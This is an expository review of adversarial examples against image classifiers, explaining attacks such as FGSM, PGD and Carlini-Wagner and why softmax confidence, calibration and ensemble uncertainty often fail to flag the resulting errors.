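# Adversarial examples as a test of whether neural networks know when they are wrong

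## Adversarial examples, confidence scores and how error detection is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. Usually the input is a photograph that a neural network labelled correctly, and the changes to its pixels are too small for a person to notice. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows two pictures of a bagel that look identical to people, but a classifier labels the second as a piano.

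Neural networks often give wrong answers to adversarial examples with high confidence. A classifier gives each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the people who deploy it would like to use that score to decide which answers to trust and which to hand to a person. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked a network that reads handwritten digits. The network got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A score that stays this high on wrong answers is useless for detecting deliberate attacks. Researchers have since proposed many other scores, some computed from a network's internal activations, and adversarial examples are a severe test for all of them.

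### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$, in most of this research an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network does this in layers. A typical layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned vector, and applies a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector of activations that comes out of a layer is that layer's *representation* of the input. The last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the *logits*, $Z(x)$, and the *softmax* function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

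$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The predicted label $C(x)$ is the class with the largest value, and that value is the *softmax confidence*. For example, logits of 5, 2 and 1 become 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the confidence is 0.936. The formula does not guarantee that the prediction has a 93.6% chance of being right, and Li and colleagues caution that such outputs are very often not probabilities, even when the literature calls them that.

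Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy $J(x,y) = -\log F(x)_y$, which is small when the network gives the true label $y$ a high softmax value. The training program does this using the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and change the pixels to raise the loss.

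Most experiments use one of three image collections:

- MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, 32 by 32 pixels each.
- ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, warn against testing a defence on MNIST alone, because MNIST's security properties seem to differ from those of CIFAR-10.

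### Perturbation budgets and three ways to attack

An adversarial example must be close to a natural input, and most work measures closeness by a norm of the difference between the two images. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of that difference, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The *perturbation budget*, usually written $\varepsilon$, is the largest distance the attacker may move the input under the chosen norm. The size of a change depends on the norm. On a 28-by-28 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 2.8. Neither norm matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which uses both.

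An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. In a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong label in advance.

**One gradient-sign step.** Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

The attack moves every pixel up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss according to the gradient at $x$. It takes one gradient computation. For a linear model such as logistic regression, it finds the worst change within an L-infinity limit. For a deep network it is an approximation, since the gradient at $x$ may be a poor guide to the loss some distance away, but it still works well enough. The digit result above used this method with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people still read the digits easily after a change of this size.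 On CIFAR-10, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a convolutional network made errors on 87.15% of the altered images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

**Repeated steps.** *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which applies the same step many times at a small size. After each step, it clips the image so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than $\varepsilon$. On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, the paper used steps of 1 per pixel, with 10 steps for $\varepsilon = 8$ and 20 for $\varepsilon = 16$. In tests on 50,000 ImageNet images, a single large step halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest values of $\varepsilon$, but accuracy then fell little further until $\varepsilon$ became very large. Repeated small steps produced finer perturbations that fooled the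 network more often.

Kurakin and colleagues also point out that none of these methods guarantees a wrong answer, but they call every output an "adversarial image". This usage can distort detection figures, because a detector that flags an altered image has not caught a mistake if the network still classifies the image correctly. In the stricter sense, an adversarial example is one on which the attack worked.

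Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put in a more general form:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $\Pi$ projects the image back into the allowed region around $x$. With an L-infinity budget, the projection clips each pixel to its allowed range. In practice, PGD adds random starting points, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) also notes. The attacker runs the attack from many random points within the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjecture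 that no attack using only gradients will do much better. They also acknowledge that isolated points with much higher loss might exist where gradient methods seldom reach, so withstanding PGD is decent evidence of robustness but not proof.

**The Carlini-Wagner attack.** The methods so far fix a budget and raise the loss inside it. Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack instead looks for the nearest image that gets a chosen wrong label $t$. Its L2 version minimises

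$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term is distance. The second is a margin between logits, which is positive while another class leads and negative once the target class is ahead. The constant $\kappa$ (kappa) sets the lead beyond which the search gains nothing more. At $\kappa = 0$ the target class only just wins, while at a higher $\kappa$ the attack continues until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by $\kappa$. With ten classes, this lead makes the softmax confidence at least $1/(1 + 9e^{-\kappa})$, which is 0.943 for $\kappa = 5$ and 0.9996 for $\kappa = 10$. The attacker can therefore choose how confident the wrong answer will be, but higher confidence requires a greater distance.

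The constant $c$ balances the two terms. If it is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the result is far from the original. Carlini and Wagner therefore find it by binary search, with 20 rounds of up to 10,000 gradient steps each. They compared seven candidate loss functions, and the best produced results about three times closer to the original than the worst. Using logits mattered because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss was around $2^{-20}$ near the natural image and $2^{-1}$ near the adversarial one, so no single value of $c$ suited the whole search. An attacker who also wants to fool a detector can keep the same form of objective and include the detector's score in $\ell$.

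Security taxonomies classify all of these procedures as *evasion*, meaning attacks on a trained model through its inputs rather than, for example, its training data. The March 2025 edition of the US standards agency's taxonomy (NIST, 2025) lists FGSM, its iterative version, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack in this category. The draft successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), dated 9 November 2026, builds on that series and keeps evasion among its keywords, though NIST (2026) describes the draft's focus as attacks on agentic systems.

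### What "knowing when it is wrong" can mean

The phrase covers at least three properties, and a network can have some of them without the others.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right, over a given set of inputs. Of the answers with confidence 0.8, about 80% should be right. The common measure, according to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

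$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration had worsened even as classification error fell, and that a simple fix, temperature scaling, was often the most effective. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single number fitted on held-out data. This never changes which logit is largest, so the network makes the same mistakes but its confidence scores are better calibrated. Even perfectly calibrated scores can be useless for detecting errors. For example, a classifier that is right 90% of the time and assigns 0.9 confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

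*Ranking* measures whether errors get lower confidence scores than correct answers. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) tests this by ordering all test images by softmax confidence, lowest first, and treating the misclassified ones as the items to find. The paper also calls softmax probability a misleading proxy for confidence when read on its own. A good ranking makes *rejection* possible, in which the operator accepts answers above a chosen threshold and sends the rest elsewhere.

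*Worst-case detection* is a much stronger demand. For an image $x$ with true label $y$, a confidence score $s$ and a threshold $\tau$, it requires that

$$C(x+\delta) = y \quad \text{or} \quad s(x+\delta) < \tau \qquad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

This property requires every answer within the perturbation budget to be either right or flagged. It is the only one that adversarial examples test directly, because an attack is a search for a $\delta$ that violates it.

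A confidence score can do perfectly on every natural test image and still fail at a point right next to each one. Calibration and ranking are measured as averages over a collection of inputs, normally natural test images, whereas the adversarial test requires the score to work for every input within reach of each image. Mądry and colleagues draw a parallel contrast for accuracy, between the expected loss on natural data and the expected value of the *largest* loss within reach of each data point. Adversarial examples barely figure in an average over natural images, and even random noise rarely produces them. Kurakin and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that networks misclassify adversarial images far more often than noisy ones, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change.

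A detector whose confidence score is always below the threshold meets the worst-case standard trivially, because it rejects every input. Meeting the standard therefore means little unless the detector's rejection rate on clean inputs is also reported. The standard may also be stricter than necessary for some systems. If nobody has a reason to attack a system, calibration and ranking might be enough, as long as its inputs continue to resemble the test data.

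### The numbers that papers report

A *detector* gives each input a score and flags the input as adversarial or untrustworthy if the score passes a threshold. Its *true positive rate* is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of clean inputs it wrongly flags. Moving the threshold to catch more adversarial inputs usually flags more clean ones too. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, with ties counting half, so it is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. On natural data, the same calculation measures how well the score ranks the network's errors as more suspicious than its correct answers.

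In a hypothetical example, a network classifies eight of ten clean images correctly, and a detector flags predictions with low softmax confidence as suspicious. An attacker then alters those eight images.

| Images | Number | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | right | 0.99 |
| Clean | 2 | right | 0.55 |
| Clean | 2 | wrong | 0.45 |
| Altered | 6 | wrong | 0.995 |
| Altered | 2 | wrong | 0.48 |

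This network looks excellent on the clean images. With five equal-width bins, the four middling predictions fall in one bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.5. For the six confident predictions, mean confidence and accuracy differ by 0.01, so the ECE is 0.006. Both errors have lower confidence than all eight correct answers, so the AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.5 rejects only the two errors.

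The same threshold flags two of the eight altered images, a true positive rate of 25%, and none of the eight originals. Raising it to 0.6 catches no more altered images and wrongly flags two originals, a false positive rate of 25%. Catching the other six altered images would require a threshold above 0.995, which would also flag every original. The AUROC for altered images against their originals is 0.25, worse than guessing, because most of the altered images get higher confidence than any original.

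Another weakness of AUROC is that it averages over thresholds no operator would choose. In use, the false positive rate usually determines whether operators can tolerate a detector. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% will produce alarms that are false about 98% of the time. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner (2017) give both rates when they report that two detectors, retrained for CIFAR-10, needed a 40% false positive rate to catch 70% of attacks. They count this as a failure in itself.

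### What the attacker knows

The same detector can look strong or useless depending on who attacks it. Carlini and Wagner (2017) separate three levels of knowledge.

An *unaware* (or "zero-knowledge") attacker attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector is present. An attacker with *partial* knowledge knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have the trained detector or the exact training data. They can train a substitute on similar data, attack that, and hope the result also works on the real system. It often does, since adversarial examples for one network tend to fool others too. An attacker with *full* knowledge also has the detector's parameters and searches for an input that fools both the classifier and the detector. An attacker who designs the attack around the detector in this way is usually called *adaptive*.

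The levels are ordered by how much the attacker knows, so a detector doesn't always need to be tested at every level. A detector that misses the unaware attacker's examples will also fail against better-informed attackers, and one that withstands a good attack with full knowledge should withstand the others.

The more common labels "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" are less reliable for showing whether an attacker knows about the detector. NIST's 2025 taxonomy defines white-box attacks broadly enough to include adaptive ones, whereas Li and colleagues mention work that uses "gray-box" for an attacker who has the classifier but not the detector. An attacker unaware of the detector may well know every weight of the classifier, so when a detection paper reports success against white-box attacks, it is worth checking whether the attacker had access to the detector as well as the classifier.

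Even when the attacker has full knowledge of a defence, the test's result depends on the attacker's skill. Carlini and Wagner found that attacking with the most obvious loss function often made a defence look significantly more robust than it was, and that a better-chosen loss function then broke it.

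## Why the softmax score can be high on a wrong answer

Softmax takes a network's logits and nothing else. Dividing the top and bottom of its formula by $e^{Z(x)_i}$ shows that only the gaps between logits matter:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{-(Z(x)_i - Z(x)_j)}}$$

Logits of 5, 2 and 1 give a softmax confidence of 0.936, and so do logits of −95, −98 and −99. If we loosely read a logit as the evidence for a class, the second set shows hardly any evidence for any class, but the confidence is the same because the leading class is just as far ahead. Softmax confidence measures that lead, which can be large even when the input resembles nothing in the training data. Since the softmax values must sum to one, a network can indicate "none of these" only by producing nearly equal logits.

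On natural images, the gap between class scores is still a good guide to whether the answer is right. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) reports that softmax confidence separated right answers from mistakes with an AUROC of 0.920 in tests on 14 publicly released CIFAR-10 networks. But an attacker can open a wide gap in favour of a wrong class with very small changes to the pixels.

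### How small changes add up

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, described adversarial examples for deep networks, but their cause was unknown. One guess was that deep networks are extremely non-linear, which would leave pockets of wrong answers scattered between the training images. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that the networks are too linear.

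Their argument starts from a linear model, which computes a score $w^\top x + b$. If an attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$, the score changes by $w^\top \eta$. When no input value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the largest possible change comes from moving each value up or down according to the sign of its weight:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad w^\top \eta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

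Here $n$ is the number of input values and $m$ is the mean absolute weight. The L-infinity size of the perturbation is $\varepsilon$ for any $n$, but its effect on the score grows with $n$.

Suppose a linear classifier with two classes takes a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 input values. Its single logit is the lead of the right class over the wrong one. If the mean absolute weight is 0.1 and the lead on the clean image is 4, the confidence is 98.2%. An attacker then changes every value by 8/255 in the harmful direction. Each change lowers the lead by only about 0.003 on average, but together they lower it by 3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255, or about 9.6. The wrong class is now ahead by 5.6, with a confidence of 99.6%.

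| Change to each input value | Lead of the right class | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.0 | right | 98.2% |
| 2/255 | 1.6 | right | 83.1% |
| 4/255 | −0.8 | wrong | 69.4% |
| 6/255 | −3.2 | wrong | 96.2% |
| 8/255 | −5.6 | wrong | 99.6% |

Random noise of the same size barely changes the confidence, because its effects on the lead mostly cancel. If every weight has magnitude 0.1 and the signs of the changes are random, the lead typically moves by about 0.17, which leaves the confidence between roughly 97.9% and 98.5%.

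Popular deep network designs are piecewise linear. Goodfellow and colleagues traced the logits of a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, while moving an image of a digit further along the gradient-sign direction. The logits followed nearly straight lines with a few bends, and the wrong answers stayed stable over a wide range of $\varepsilon$. Models without hidden layers did no better. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the error rate of a logistic regression that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%, and a shallow softmax classifier for all ten digits misclassified 99.9% of the altered images with an average confidence of 79.3%.

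The best-known picture in the field comes from the same paper. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one gradient-sign step with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store, it labelled the altered photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Any confidence threshold low enough to accept the correct label would therefore also accept the wrong one.

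To test how much linearity explains, Goodfellow and colleagues compared the mistakes that different models made on the same attacked digits. When the maxout network and the shallow softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the maxout network and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which scores an input by its distance from learned centres. They took this as a sign that linear behaviour is a major cause of shared mistakes, but conceded that it doesn't account for all of them. The shift in the formula grows in proportion to $n$ only if the average weight stays the same as inputs are added, and training might well produce smaller weights for larger images. Linearity still explains the high confidence. If the logits keep moving in nearly straight lines, an attack that has changed the label can continue in the same direction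 and widen the gap between the wrong class's logit and the others.

### What a confidence threshold catches

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs where its two highest logits tie, and there the softmax confidence can't exceed 0.5. An attack that stops just past the boundary therefore produces a wrong answer with confidence not much above 0.5, which a threshold of 0.9 would catch. Szegedy and colleagues' attack was of this kind, since it searched for the closest image with a chosen wrong label. Carlini and Wagner's attack is also of this kind when its confidence setting $\kappa$ is zero.

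In the two-class example, a threshold of 0.9 catches the attack at 4/255 but misses it at 6/255. The operator can raise the threshold to at most 0.982, because a higher one would also reject the clean image. To match that score, the attacker must turn a lead of 4 for the right class into a lead of 4 for the wrong one, which takes twice the change needed to reach the boundary (6.6/255 instead of 3.3/255). So in a linear model with two classes, a threshold that accepts the clean image at most doubles the change the attacker has to make.

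*New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which describes a tool for running several attacks together, recommends that an attacker facing a confidence threshold prefer whichever of two misclassified images has the higher confidence. It also recommends using the remaining computation on images whose wrong answers are still below the threshold. Minimum-distance attacks are the wrong test for a threshold, though they remain useful for plotting error rates against perturbation budgets.

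Experiments support this. *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* (2017) picked the most confident adversarial example it could find for each image. Against networks with ordinary training, many of these examples passed a confidence threshold of 0.99 even at the smallest attack radius in the study, 0.01. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) ran 80 steps of PGD against ordinary networks for four image collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The last column below gives the share of attacked images that pass a confidence threshold set to accept 95% of clean images.

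| Images | L-infinity budget | Mean confidence, clean | Mean confidence, attacked | AUROC | Attacked images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.358 | 99.2% |
| SVHN | 0.1 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.004 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.949 | 1.000 | 0.034 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 0.751 | 0.999 | 0.010 | 100% |

These budgets are large (0.1 is about 25/255), but softmax confidence also fails at smaller ones. Kalita and Singh attacked their 14 networks using ten-step PGD with budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The AUROC for separating attacked images from clean ones by softmax confidence was 0.370, 0.105 and 0.023, which is worse than guessing even at the smallest budget. They also tried the energy score, which is based on the sum in softmax's denominator and so does depend on the overall size of the logits. It did about as badly, at 0.366, 0.106 and 0.022, so the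 attacked images evidently had large logits as well as large gaps between them.

Natural damage to images has a milder effect than an attack. Both can make softmax confidence very badly calibrated, but an attack also makes it rank wrong answers above right ones. When Kalita and Singh ran the same networks on images with added noise, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.38. Over 19 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and simulated weather, confidence still ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.835.

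Flagging unusually confident answers would work against the attack that produced the AUROC of 0.023, but an attacker who expects this can stop before the confidence gets that high. In the two-class example, a change of about 6.6/255 gives the wrong answer exactly the clean image's confidence, so no rule based on confidence alone can tell the two apart. A fair test of a confidence threshold therefore has to let the attacker target the score. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) does this by setting the threshold to keep 99% of correctly classified clean images and then using PGD to maximise confidence in wrong answers.

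### Why temperature scaling does not help

In the two-class example, temperature scaling divides the logit leads of the clean and the attacked image by the same number $T$, which is fitted on clean images. With $T = 2$, the network's confidence falls from 98.2% to 88.1% on the clean image and from 99.6% to 94.4% on the attacked image. The attacked image still gets the higher score, as it would at any other temperature.

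With more than two classes, confidence depends on several gaps between logits, so changing the temperature can change how some images rank by confidence. In practice the effect is tiny. Kalita and Singh measured how well confidence picked out mistakes on clean images in 48 runs with convolutional networks, and the average AUROC was 0.876 both before and after temperature scaling.

An operator could fit $T$ on attacked images instead. Nearly all the answers on those images are wrong, so $T$ would have to be very large to bring their confidence down, and the network would then be badly underconfident on clean images. A single $T$ can't be right for both groups, and using a different $T$ for each would require some other way to tell attacked images from clean ones.

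### High confidence far from any training image

Confidence can also be high on images that people can't recognise. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, generated such images with an evolutionary algorithm, which mutated images at random and kept the highest-scoring image so far for each class. In every run against a digit classifier, the algorithm took fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognisable images that the classifier labelled as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

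High confidence was harder to reach on ImageNet. When the program mutated pixels independently, the median confidence after 20,000 generations was only 21.59%, although the images for 45 classes reached 99% or more. A different encoding, which favours symmetry and repetition, reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Its images often had a distinctive feature of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". Nguyen and colleagues explain that the images needed only features that set one class apart from the others, not the rest of what makes an object typical. One would expect this from a score that measures the gaps between class scores. Extra copies of a feature, which natural images rarely contain, often raised the confidence further.

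Random noise often gets a high softmax score, even without a search for inputs that fool the network. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise to a maxout network trained to classify digits, and counted an error whenever any class scored above 0.5. The error rate was 98.35%, with an average confidence of 92.8% on the errors. When they replaced the softmax layer with independent outputs that need not sum to one, the error rate fell to 68%. Requiring the scores to sum to one is therefore part of the problem, but most of the errors remained without that requirement.

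Hein and colleagues proved a general result about this. It covers networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU activations, including those with convolutions, residual connections, and max or average pooling. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and inside each region its logits are a linear function plus a constant, $Vz + a$. Take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the point $\alpha x$ eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the lead of class $k$ over class $j$ is

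$$\alpha \, (v_k - v_j)^\top x + (a_k - a_j)$$

where $v_k$ and $v_j$ are rows of $V$. Provided that no two rows of $V$ are identical, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition, one class has the largest $v_k^\top x$ for almost every $x$. Its lead over every other class then grows without limit as $\alpha$ grows, and its softmax confidence tends to 1. A different temperature only changes how far out one has to go.

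The theorem describes a limit at infinity, whereas an adversarial example stays within $\varepsilon$ of a natural image. Inside one region, a perturbation can change the lead by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute differences between the two rows, and the theorem doesn't establish whether that amount is large or small. As Hein and colleagues point out, the theorem also doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded. Like the linear argument, it relies on logits changing linearly, but it can't show that a network is vulnerable to small changes.

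Their experiments partly extend the result for distant inputs to valid images. They scaled up images of uniform noise until an ordinary network gave 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for MNIST. When they moved these inputs back into the valid pixel range, the network still gave confidence above 95% on between 98.7% and 99.9% of them, depending on the dataset. The resulting images are valid but do not resemble slightly altered photographs.

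Some classifiers become less confident on inputs unlike their training data. Hein and colleagues also proved that the confidence of an RBF network approaches an even split between the classes far from all the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a shallow RBF network also had low confidence when small perturbations fooled it. The network got 55.4% of the perturbed digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. However, RBF units generalise poorly, and the deeper versions they tried were hard to train. Detectors based on density or nearest neighbours are designed to flag unfamiliar inputs using an ordinary network's representations.

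### Confidence under attack in current vision models

Much of this evidence comes from small networks, so large pretrained models need to be checked too. CLIP, a widely used example, classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "This is a photo of a dog" and picking the best match, so it can use categories it wasn't specifically trained on. Its logits are cosine similarities divided by a temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, a difference of 0.05 between the two best similarities gives a logit gap of 5, or odds of about 148 to 1, whether the similarities are 0.30 and 0.25 or 0.10 and 0.05.

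Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, attacked CLIP on 16 datasets, ranging from everyday objects to satellite images and tissue samples, changing each pixel value by at most 1/255. Average accuracy fell from 64.45% on clean images to 3.46% under 100-step PGD, 4.06% under a 100-step Carlini-Wagner attack, and 0.51% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the softmax output, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. Under all three attacks, uncertainty fell along with accuracy on most datasets, so CLIP was usually more certain about the attacked images than about the originals.

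Their remedy, called UCAT, fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on attacked images. It converts each similarity into a positive number that stands for evidence for that class:

$$\alpha_k = \exp\!\left(\frac{\cos(\text{image}, \text{text}_k) + 1}{0.07}\right)$$

These numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Their ratios show which classes the model rates as more likely, and their sum shows the total evidence, which softmax discards. The training loss rewards the right label on the attacked image and penalises any difference between the Dirichlet distributions for the attacked and clean images.

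Models fine-tuned with UCAT on a single dataset had an average accuracy of 32.20% under PGD, 31.41% under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 30.58% under AutoAttack, while their clean accuracy fell to 54.17%. In a version trained and tested with budgets of 2/255, UCAT had lower calibration error under AutoAttack than earlier fine-tuning methods, but its accuracy was only 20.67%. Keeping the total evidence seems to help, since clean accuracy was 45.05% and accuracy under AutoAttack 28.80% when Lu and colleagues matched the softmax outputs of clean and attacked images instead. The result also depends on how the difference between the distributions is measured. Swapping the two distributions in the penalty gave lower accuracy than either method (36.72% clean and 24.36% under AutoAttack). The attacks in these tests targeted the label, and an attack that also targeted UCAT's uncertainty estimate would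 be a harder test.

Other work suggests that CLIP is not a special case. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) found that detectors of AI-generated images became confidently wrong on altered synthetic images, and their calibration error rose. The training method also seems to matter. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) found that small CIFAR-10 networks trained with ordinary supervision were more prone to overconfident mistakes than those trained by reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to the supervised networks' larger and steadier gradients, which let each PGD step move the wrong logit further. But PGD may only have had trouble finding the confident mistakes in the networks trained by reinforcement learning.

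An attack doesn't always lower a model's uncertainty. *AEGIS* (2026) reports that the entropy of an image classifier that outputs a Dirichlet distribution consistently rose on attacked inputs, including those made with FGSM and PGD. But FGSM and PGD in their usual form only raise the classification loss, and do not try to keep the entropy low. An attacker can target confidence separately, even without changing the label. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) demonstrates an attack on models that answer questions about images, which changes the confidence attached to an answer but not the answer itself. It builds on ACE, a 2021 attack on image classifiers that lowers the softmax confidence of right answers and raises that of wrong ones, leaving the answers and therefore the accuracy unchanged. An operator who relies on the score will then hand over the right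 answers for checking and let the wrong ones through.

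## Uncertainty from dropout, ensembles and Bayesian networks under attack

Softmax confidence comes from one network, but training could have produced many others that fit the same data about as well. These networks must agree near the training data but can differ far from it, so if they disagree about an input, none of their predictions for it is reliable. An attack that exploits a chance feature of one network might not work on the others, and their disagreement would then reveal it. But adversarial examples for one network often fool others too.

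### How to get several plausible networks

A Bayesian neural network treats its weights $\omega$ as uncertain. It starts from a prior distribution over weights, and the training data $\mathcal{D}$ turn this into a posterior distribution $p(\omega \mid \mathcal{D})$, which favours weights that fit the data. To classify an input, it averages the predictions of all these networks:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\omega$$

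Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a deep network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes closest by drawing weights from the posterior in a long simulation, but it does not scale well to large datasets. Variational inference needs less computation because it fits a simpler distribution to the posterior and draws weights from that.

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. It sets a random selection of activations to zero at each training step, and people normally switch it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same input through the network many times. Each pass drops a different random selection, so it in effect uses a slightly different network, and the procedure is a rough form of variational inference. To build an ensemble, people instead train several networks from different random starting weights. This takes more computation, but the networks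 can differ more.

A network with Dirichlet outputs, such as UCAT, needs only one pass because the sum of its outputs measures the total evidence. The outputs (2, 1, 1) and (200, 100, 100) both give probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, but the first represents far less evidence, as if the networks in an ensemble had disagreed. However, a single network computes this total, so an attacker can follow its gradient as easily as a logit's.

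### Entropy, mutual information and variance

Smith and Gal (2018) distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input. For example, a badly written digit may look like both a 1 and a 7, and more training data would not resolve the ambiguity. *Epistemic* uncertainty arises when the training data may contain too little that resembles the input, so that different networks that fit the training data give different answers.

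Predictive entropy is the entropy $H$ of the averaged prediction, and it is high in both cases. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the separate predictions $p_1, \dots, p_T$, which leaves only the part due to disagreement:

$$I = H\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_i\Big] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_i H[p_i]$$

A simpler score is the variance of the softmax outputs over dropout passes, which Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, used to detect attacks:

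$$U = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i \|p_i\|^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_i\Big\|^2$$

Suppose a two-class classifier makes two passes, with outputs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Each output has a squared length of 0.82. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), with a squared length of 0.5, so the variance score is 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32.

| Two passes | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Variance score |
|---|---|---|---|
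| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.32 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.325 | 0 | 0 |

If the right answer is the first class, the last row is a unanimous mistake, and neither measure of disagreement registers it at all.

The variance score and mutual information behave alike because, as Smith and Gal show, replacing each $\log p$ in the mutual information with its first-order approximation, $p - 1$, gives exactly the sum of the variances.

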